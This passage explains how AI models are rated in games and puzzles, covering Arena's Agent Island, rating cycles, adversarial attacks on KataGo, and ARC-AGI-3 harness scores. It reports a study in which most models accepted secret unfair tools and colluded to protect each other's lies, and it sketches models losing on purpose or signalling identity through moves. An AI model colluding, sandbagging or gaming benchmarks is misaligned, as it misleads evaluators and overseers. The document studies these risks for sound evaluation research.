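Along with the October funding, Arena introduced an Alignment Index to detect behavior that an ordinary preference vote may miss. It measures whether a model takes actions the user didn't request, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

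The index addresses a weakness of voting, since visitors may reward a model for confidently reporting work it hasn't done. It also makes Arena's independence more important, because a poor honesty result could hurt an Arena customer more than a slightly lower popularity ranking.

Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was taking on that role. Angelopoulos calls the site "free and independent". TechCrunch (2026) had asked the founders in March how they could be neutral when some of the companies they rank also back them, and the discussion turned to what they call "structural neutrality". Arena promises in its published rules to treat every model the same in the voting, but the rules don't require it to disclose how much each developer pays or how many private versions a developer tested before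 getting a winning score.

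## Models playing against each other

Arena's ratings depend on what its visitors like. When models play chess against each other, the rules determine the winner, so a flattering tone doesn't help. Supporters also say these contests can't saturate, because a better player can always beat the current champion. The rating scale has no upper limit, but a rating measures how a player does against a particular group of opponents, so it can change when the group changes, even if the player doesn't.

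### Agent Island

Agent Island, which Murphy designed to avoid saturation, is a game of persuasion modeled on the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote each other out:

1. Software picks seven different models at random and hides their names.
2. Each player in turn chooses another player for a private conversation.
3. Each player gives a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
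4. The players vote in secret, and the one with the most votes is out.
5. All the players update their notes. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until two players remain.
6. The two finalists give a last speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

A player has to survive the votes without making enemies of the players it helps to remove, because they form the jury.

The rating method extends Arena's Bradley–Terry model to more than two players. Each model has a skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is its own skill divided by the total skill of all seven players:

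P(i wins) = λ_i / (λ_1 + … + λ_7).

The method starts each model's skill estimate at about 1, which keeps models with few games away from the extremes. GPT-5.4 Pro lost the only game it played but still ranks 20th of 49, with a 95% range for its skill of 0.02 to 3.35.

In the results from May 2026, which cover 999 games, GPT-5.5 leads with a skill of 5.64 (95% range 3.73 to 7.97), followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 should win 5.64/11.64 of its games, or 48%, while a player equal to the others would win 14%. GPT-5.5 won 68 of 152, or 45%. Its lead over GPT-5.2 corresponds to about 104 points on Arena's scale and is very unlikely to be due to luck. The order of second and third place is much less certain, with about a 66% chance that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

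Agent Island therefore hadn't saturated by May 2026. But Murphy acknowledges that it could if new models stop getting better at the game. The leading models would then beat each other about equally often, and their ratings would bunch together as scores do near the top of a fixed test.

Telling the models apart would also take many games, because each game has only one winner. To distinguish a model that wins 16% of its games from one that wins 14%, an organizer would need about 2,500 games from each. Rewarding second and third place too would speed this up, but the game would no longer be winner-take-all.

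There is no answer key to memorize, but Murphy publishes the full record of every game, including private conversations and the reasons players gave for their votes. A developer could train a model on these records to learn which speeches win votes from a jury of current models. The model's rating would rise, but it might not become more persuasive to people, or to models that judge speeches differently.

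The rating formula also assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Murphy points out that Agent Island's results cast doubt on this, because jurors tend to favor finalists from their own company.

### Rock, paper and two copies of scissors

A single rating also fails to predict who wins when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose three programs play rock, paper, scissors, and one always plays rock, one always plays paper, and one always plays scissors. Each program beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The ratings predict an even contest between rock and paper, although paper wins every time.

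Now suppose somebody enters a second copy of scissors. All the players meet equally often, and the two copies split their games against each other:

| Player | Share of games won before | Share won after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% | +92 |
| Each scissors | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 33% | −92 |

Rock now leads, though no player has improved. The last column gives the ratings that best fit the results. They predict that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, but paper always wins. With ten copies of scissors, rock would win 91% of its games.

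*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses almost the same example to show that anyone can inflate a player's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats. A developer could raise rock's rating by entering more copies of scissors, without changing rock.

It can also happen by accident, because companies often release several similar models. OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models on Agent Island. If those models share a weakness, a rival that exploits it will get a higher rating than if OpenAI had entered only one.

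Cycles occur between serious players too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three Go programs: two versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on its "value" network and the other on its "policy" network, and an older program called Zen. The table compares their actual results with the predictions of ordinary ratings, called Elo ratings after the inventor of the chess system:

| Match | Actual wins for the first program | Predicted by Elo ratings |
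|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The higher-rated model is more likely to lose in two of the three matches. More games wouldn't fix this, because no set of three ratings can represent a cycle in which each model beats one opponent and loses to the other.

How much this matters for a leaderboard depends on how common cycles are among the best players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles become rarer as skill rises above the middle of the range. In the paper's comparison, the height of a spinning top represents skill, and its width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, and widest in the middle. It narrows again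 toward the upper tip, where the best players beat nearly everybody whatever their style.

To test this, they studied nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. They typically created about 1,000 computer players per game by varying how far ahead a program looked and how it broke ties, and added some that tried to lose. They found a mixed team that no other player could beat on average, set its members aside, and repeated the process with the rest. A large team means that many styles are needed to cover each other's weaknesses. Teams were largest at middling skill and smaller among the weakest and strongest players. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, between players on a public website.

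If the picture is right, ratings should be most reliable among players who are close to the best possible play, but a leaderboard's top model may be far from that. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that a program trained to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is weak against everyone else.

### Ratings that allow for cycles and copies

One repair is to give each player more numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a multidimensional Elo rating, which in its simplest form adds two style numbers, a and b, to the ordinary rating R. The predicted chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

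P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂ + a₁b₂ − b₁a₂)/400)).

If each player's a and b are the coordinates of an arrow, the extra term is positive when player 2's arrow points less than half a turn counterclockwise from player 1's. Three arrows a third of a turn apart therefore reproduce rock, paper, scissors. On the three Go programs, this method correctly identified the favorite in every match. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that copies of a player can still distort the method's results.

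The other proposal, Nash averaging, is meant to handle copies of the same player. Two imaginary captains each secretly choose a mix of players, and a player drawn from one mix plays a player drawn from the other. The method finds the mix that no other mix can beat on average, and scores every player by its results against that mix. If several mixes qualify, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly across players.

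In rock, paper, scissors, the mix is one third of each. Adding a second scissors leaves rock and paper at one third each and gives each copy of scissors one sixth. Every player breaks even against this mix, so rock gains nothing from the extra scissors.

The same method, Nash averaging, can weight tasks as well as players. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The best programs had appeared better than people under a simple average, but the human tied for first under Nash averaging, which suggests that the collection had too many games that programs were good at.

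These scores have drawbacks for a public leaderboard. If one player beats everybody, the mix contains only that player, and the method ignores all games between the others. A small change in results can change the mix suddenly. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, it jumps from an even split between two players to a single player. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that users can't give more weight to the tasks they care about, since the method treats repeated tasks as redundant.

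Nash averaging was also designed for two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A later method extended it to games with more players, such as Agent Island, but lost the guarantee that adding copies doesn't change the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a general method that restores this guarantee.

### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program that learned through training to beat KataGo almost every time, without becoming good at Go.

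KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their program, the adversary, play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

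The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired version. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

Go programs normally play better when they examine more positions before each move. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

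Yet the adversary plays like a beginner. A member of the research team who was new to Go beat it. Wang and colleagues also put it on a Go website for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

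A ladder could give the adversary almost any rating, depending on its opponents. If it played only KataGo, which is superhuman, winning 97.3% of the games would put it about 620 points above KataGo. If most of its opponents were amateurs, its rating would be near the bottom. Both ratings would correctly summarize the games played, but the first would greatly overstate the adversary's skill at Go.

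KataGo's high rating could also be misleading. It had earned that rating against a wide range of opponents, and human players had studied its games for years, but the researchers knew of nobody who had used this weakness before. A Go expert on the team then learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a game against a professional hopeless.

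### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each:

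| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Smaller ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

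In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from capturing back.

The defenses made some attacks harder. The December 2023 version lost 27% of games to the ring attack when it examined 65,536 positions per move, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. After the nine rounds of training, the defender could beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time when the defender examined 512 positions per move and 4% of the time when it examined 4,096.

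Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack is fairly easy, but defending against all its variations is much harder. People have little trouble with these variations because the shape of the ring hardly changes the right response. KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes it saw in training.

On a ladder of language models, a developer could likewise train an entrant to exploit the leader, since anyone can pay to play against a commercial model. This would be easiest on a small ladder where many of the games are against the leader. Agent Island makes it harder by drawing players at random and hiding their names, so an attack would have to work on many models. Publishing the results for every pair would help reveal an attack, because an entrant that beats the champion but loses to the weakest models is probably exploiting a specific flaw. Organizers could also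 train an opponent to beat the champion, as these researchers did, and report how much effort it took.

### Does a game ranking predict anything else?

Kaggle Game Arena is the best-known series of contests between commercial models. Kaggle, which Google owns, launched it in 2025 with a knockout chess tournament for eight models. OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom. The winner faced only three opponents, and Kaggle based its rankings on separate games between every pair of models.

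Google promised more than a hundred games per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but Chessdom quotes the organizers as saying "40+". Ignoring draws, a model that played seven equal opponents would have a rating with a standard error of about 21 points after 40 games against each, or about 13 points after a hundred.

*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a launch announcement that said models were playing games "not very well atm". In the spinning-top picture, players this weak belong near the wide middle, where cycles are most common and a single rating is least reliable.

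In early 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk and vote to find the werewolves hidden among them. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The leading companies have since released newer models, so those results are out of date. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says the two models were good at spotting players whose votes didn't match their public claims. It ranks Werewolf players by an "Equilibrium Rating", a name that suggests a method related to Nash averaging.

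Success at Werewolf doesn't seem to have carried over to Agent Island, which also involves speeches, alliances and votes, as it should have if it reflected a general social ability. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the top two at Werewolf in January, ranked 34th of 49 on Agent Island in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a newer version of the other top model, ranked 14th. Some of the models above them were new, but o3, the 2025 chess winner, also ranked above both.

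The comparison is rough because the two games had different opponents, instructions and rating methods, and Gemini 3 Flash played relatively few games on Agent Island. The games also reward different skills, such as catching liars in Werewolf and winning the support of players one has helped to eliminate in Agent Island. But if ranks differ this much between two games about talking and voting, a buyer shouldn't expect either rank to predict how well a model negotiates a contract.

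CodeClash, a benchmark from late 2025, is closer to practical work. Models write programs that compete in games, and revise their code between rounds after studying the results. Its first results covered eight models and six games. The top models lost every round against expert human programmers, so a model could lead the ranking and still be far from expert level. A ranking that includes only models can't show this, because ratings measure only the differences between entrants. Adding a few fixed opponents of known strength would help, as anchor models do on refreshed tests.

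Larger and newer models tend to do better at most things, so their game ratings will probably correlate with their scores on other tests. A study of whether game rankings predict anything else would therefore have to control for general ability. It could compare models with similar overall scores and check whether the better Werewolf players are also better at, for example, noticing contradictions in witness statements.

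### Jurors who favor their own company

A contest also allows entrants to help each other. Murphy examined Agent Island finals between models from two different companies. A finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get a vote from a juror from the same company than from other jurors (95% range 4.7 to 11.8), after adjusting for how popular each company's models were overall. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models. The estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were also positive, but each could be due to chance.

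This bias could arise without any agreement between the models. The game hides their names, so a juror may be favoring arguments similar to those it would have made itself. Researchers could test this by having another model rewrite all the speeches in one style before the jury reads them. If the preference disappeared, style would probably be the cause.

The bias can change results even if it is unintended. Suppose five jurors are each equally likely to vote for either finalist. One juror's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. If one juror becomes 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for one finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises by about 3 points. Three such jurors raise it by about 9.

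Companies with many entrants are more likely to have jurors that favor them, which helps OpenAI, with 11 models in the pool. Favoritism can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both come from OpenAI. It could matter more in close contests between companies, such as the one between GPT-5.4 in fourth place and Claude Opus 4.7 in fifth. Since Murphy publishes every vote, anyone can recalculate the winners without the votes jurors cast for their own company's models and see whether the order changes.

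### Secret alliances

Players can make deals without cheating. In one published Agent Island game, two players used their first private conversation to agree not to vote against each other, which the rules allow. A deal becomes cheating when it gives players a hidden advantage that the rules don't give everyone.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would accept such an advantage in two games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and may lie about what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps a shared river clean.

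The researchers offered a player either a private channel to one other player or a set of secret hints for the two of them. They described the tool as secret and unfair to everyone else, and the player could refuse it. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but nearly always chose Claude as its partner, so only 3% of those alliances went ahead.

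Whether models accepted the offer depended heavily on its wording. When the offer still described a private tool but no longer called it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also responded differently depending on the description. The larger models almost always refused when the offer raised ethical concerns.

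Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer in every case, because a real attacker wouldn't describe a tool as unfair. But a model that receives a neutral offer from the game's designer may reasonably think the tool is part of the game. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52% when the offer no longer mentioned the designer, although most of the other models that had accepted it still did. Accepting despite an explicit warning is therefore better evidence of a willingness to cheat than accepting under neutral wording.

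To measure how the alliances affected results, the researchers had four small open models play full games. Once two players in Liar's Bar had a private channel, they challenged at 30.7% of opportunities, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Their scores rose mainly because they protected each other's lies, which is a clear case of benchmark gaming. Larger models might use the tools differently, but the researchers tested only whether those models would accept them.

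These models were responding to an offer from the researchers. A developer could go further and train its weaker models to lose to its best one. Suppose the best model plays ten equally strong opponents, four of them from the same company. If those four lose on purpose, the best model will win seven games on average instead of five.

Hiding the models' names wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because players can identify themselves through their moves. Czarnecki and colleagues use this possibility to prove that games contain very long cycles. The hypothetical players in their proof first use harmless moves to spell out who they are, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. In Go, each player could send at least 1,000 bits of information this way before the game was decided, far more than it would need to identify the company that made it.

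There is no public evidence that any developer has done this. An organizer can guard against it by not rating games between models from the same company. Nash averaging would also remove the benefit in this example, because the unbeatable mix would exclude the four models that lose on purpose, so the best model would get no credit for beating them.

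## Unfamiliar games and simulations without a top score

Players of chess, Werewolf and Agent Island know the rules before they start, so developers know what to train models for. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model neither rules nor a goal, and official scores come from games that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. On September 3, the Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Models clearly became much better at these games, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain carries over to other unfamiliar tasks.

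### How the games work

Each game has at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player has up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player knows which actions are available but has to find out what they do, what counts as winning, and how the rules of one level carry over to the next. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures, because these might give away the goal.

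*ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's technical report, describes two checks that the designers run on each new game. To check that the game is novel, they apply the program-length test described earlier, which flags a game if one short program could solve both it and an existing game. To check that the game can't easily be won by luck, software makes up to a million random moves, which must not win any level after the first. The software also maps the positions a player can reach to estimate how often random play would win. The limit is 1 in 10,000, except on the first level, which is a tutorial and may be easier. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level 1 time in 355.

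These checks rule out success by blind luck but not by patient searching. StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest in 2025, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and explored as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

The 135 finished games form three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are deliberately easier than the others. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through the companies' interfaces, and 55 fully private games for a Kaggle competition. The private games also differ in kind from the public ones.

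A high score on the public games is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones. To show this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves people had made.

### Scoring by the number of actions

If people need h actions to complete a level and a model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

The Foundation tested about ten members of the public on each game, and h is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. This scoring penalizes StochasticGoose's method. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a study of an agent that plays the games, also gives 115%.

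Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A model that completes only the first level, using twice as many actions as a human, gets 25% of 1/21, or 1.2%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that stops after three levels gets at most 6/21, or 29%, however few actions it used. The final score is the average over all the games and can't exceed 100%.

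A score below 1% can therefore come from a model that gets through several first levels slowly and never gets further.

The Foundation's claim that humans score 100% means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person would complete them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) were successful. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

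### From below 1% to 99.9%

Published scores for the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 differ. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave 0.26% for "frontier AI", which was GPT-5.4's score in the first edition of the technical report. The Decoder reported at the time that this edition gave 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok-4.20. The April 20 edition gives 0.50% for Opus, 0.40% for Gemini, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok.

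The Foundation changed the scoring between the two editions. It switched the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Both changes raise scores, so they can explain why three models' scores rose but not why GPT-5.4's fell. Rounding doesn't explain the drop either, since 0.26% would round to 0.3%. The Foundation may have run the models again. The April figures are the better starting point because they use the same rules as later results.

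The table shows how scores changed during 2026. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the provider adapter uses the model company's own tools for managing memory.

| Reported | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, for the March launch | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
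| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |
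| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | Fully private | Its own | 72.56% |

Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. The set of games behind each score follows from the Foundation's rules about which games it uses for which purpose. Tufa Labs won the competition, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

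In the spring, models still failed in basic ways. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning during them. The models would notice what a single action did without working out the general rule, or mistake the game for one they already knew. Sometimes they passed an early level without learning anything that helped on the next.

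The most widely quoted comparison, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra, uses scores from two different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. That is still a rise of almost 55 percentage points in less than two months.

The test no longer separates the leading models when they run with the provider adapter. It still separates them with the standard harness, but some of that difference may come from how well each model works with a limited memory.

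### What the harness changes

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the standard harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, when the record of a game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 pictures would reach the limit.

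OpenAI tried two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol was scored on the public games and Opus 5 on the harder semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% with the standard harness, according to *Algebraic World Model* (2026), slightly ahead of Sol even without the extra settings.

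François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He would still exclude a harness that was built to solve the test or that contains information about its format. The Foundation now publishes results for both the standard harness and the provider adapter.

The choice between them made more difference to Astra than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results by reasoning effort:

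| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

TNW notes that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The adapter also reduced the cost, because a model that retains what it has learned needs fewer turns and less thinking on each. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

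### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Independent developers have built more elaborate harnesses. Many of them have the model write a small program that imitates the game, which NVIDIA's version, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), does roughly as follows:

1. The model reduces the picture to the few facts that seem to matter, such as the player's position.
2. It writes code that predicts how each action will change those facts.
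3. After every real action, it compares the prediction with what happened and corrects the code if they differ.
4. Once the predictions are reliable, it uses the code to search for a winning route.

Only actions in the real game count toward the score, so the model can use extra computation to try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game and then take fewer actions in the real one.

All the scores in this table come from the public games:

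| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | Score with the other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Rodionov's coding agent | About 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | Algebraic World Model | 99.9% |

TNW reports that another NVIDIA harness let Opus 5 complete every level. This was almost certainly on the public games, since outside developers can't run the private ones. Strands Agents, a maker of tools for building AI agents, advertises a score of 99.95%. Its harness stores the game's history in an outside log and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind it, this method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and WorldModeler, two specialized harnesses with similar scores.

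Some of these results don't measure how a system handles a game that is new to it. Agno, another company with an agent harness, says its 100% runs used lessons saved from earlier runs. In 22 of the 25 games, Algebraic World Model's certified result followed uncertified sessions in the same run, so the system had probably learned something about the game before the official count began.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) suggests that the strongest models need less of this engineering than their developers assumed. It compared four versions of an agent. The simplest kept its theory of the game in ordinary text, though it could also write code. The most elaborate had to maintain a program that reproduced every recorded picture exactly. With two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the elaborate version always did best, sometimes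 narrowly, but switching to a stronger model often helped more than switching to a more elaborate version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the simple version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

Rodionov warns that this shows only that the public set is saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them.

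### Memory, engineering or practice

The gap between Astra's two scores is good evidence that the standard harness understates a model's ability. The model and the games were the same, and the adapter contained no advice about how to play. People would also do badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move. For someone buying a model for a product that keeps the model's reasoning, 99.9% is probably the more relevant score.

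Better memory can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, though, because both scores came from the standard harness. The models themselves must have improved, either at handling unfamiliar situations in general or at playing this kind of game.

Engineering fitted to the test explains more of the results on public games. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. The hand-built strategy helped only where it suited the game. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

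The Kaggle competition shows that engineering can also help on hidden games. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with a harness that lets a small open model play by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that its handmade tools hurt the model's performance, while better base models helped. The third-place entrant found that results on the public games didn't predict leaderboard results well. By December, Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% on the fully private set, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness on the semi-private set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a system developed for this one competition had matched one of the best general models, so a high score alone doesn't show that a system can do much else.

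Practice on similar games is the hardest explanation to rule out. Developers have had access to the 25 public games and recordings of people playing them, and they could have used models to invent more games, as they could with the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The private games have different rules but the same grid, colors, controls and level system. A model could also learn useful habits from practice, such as testing each key once before making a plan. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way.

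The semi-private games have no public recordings, which rules out the simplest kind of gaming, where Astra or its developer copies answers from such recordings. Answers could have leaked through OpenAI's own servers, where earlier OpenAI models had played the same games. But those models scored only 0.2% or 7.8%, so they would have left few solutions in the logs and seen few of the later levels, which count most toward the score.

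That protection is weaker for later models. When Astra completed almost everything in September, nearly full solutions to all 55 games passed through OpenAI's servers. The credibility of GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% therefore depends more on whether OpenAI used those records. The Foundation could check for leaks by running a downloadable model from the same company on both private sets, if the two sets are equally difficult. If the model did much better on the semi-private set, it had probably seen some of that set before.

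With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. But a model that had seen the solutions would also need few actions. The order of its moves is better evidence, because a player who remembers the solution can skip the actions a new player needs to find out what the keys do. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves, which suggests that it was working the games out.

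A run that uses few actions can still be expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. Human testers received about $130 for a session in which they completed about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

Results on other tests were less impressive. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. On the company's coding index, it tied with two Anthropic models and trailed a third. It did improve on long office tasks. If Astra had become several times better at dealing with new situations in general, it would probably have gained more on these other tests, though they may depend less on working out unfamiliar rules.

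The Foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not call the model AGI, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real problems. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will involve inventing new ideas and should appear in early 2027. An easier check would keep the hidden rules of the current games but change the format, with a different grid, different controls and no levels. If a model's score fell sharply while people did as well as before, practice with the format had probably helped the model.

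### A score in dollars

Less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, one system reached the top of its scale. Removing the maximum score would leave room for higher results, but the Foundation included it to keep a single exploit from dominating a model's total. In the Foundation's example, people need 20 actions to finish a level, and a model finds a bug that lets it finish in two. Without the cap, the model would score (20/2)², or 10,000%, on that level, enough to outweigh all its other results.

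Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, has no maximum score. In its second version, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. The model's score is its bank balance at the end.

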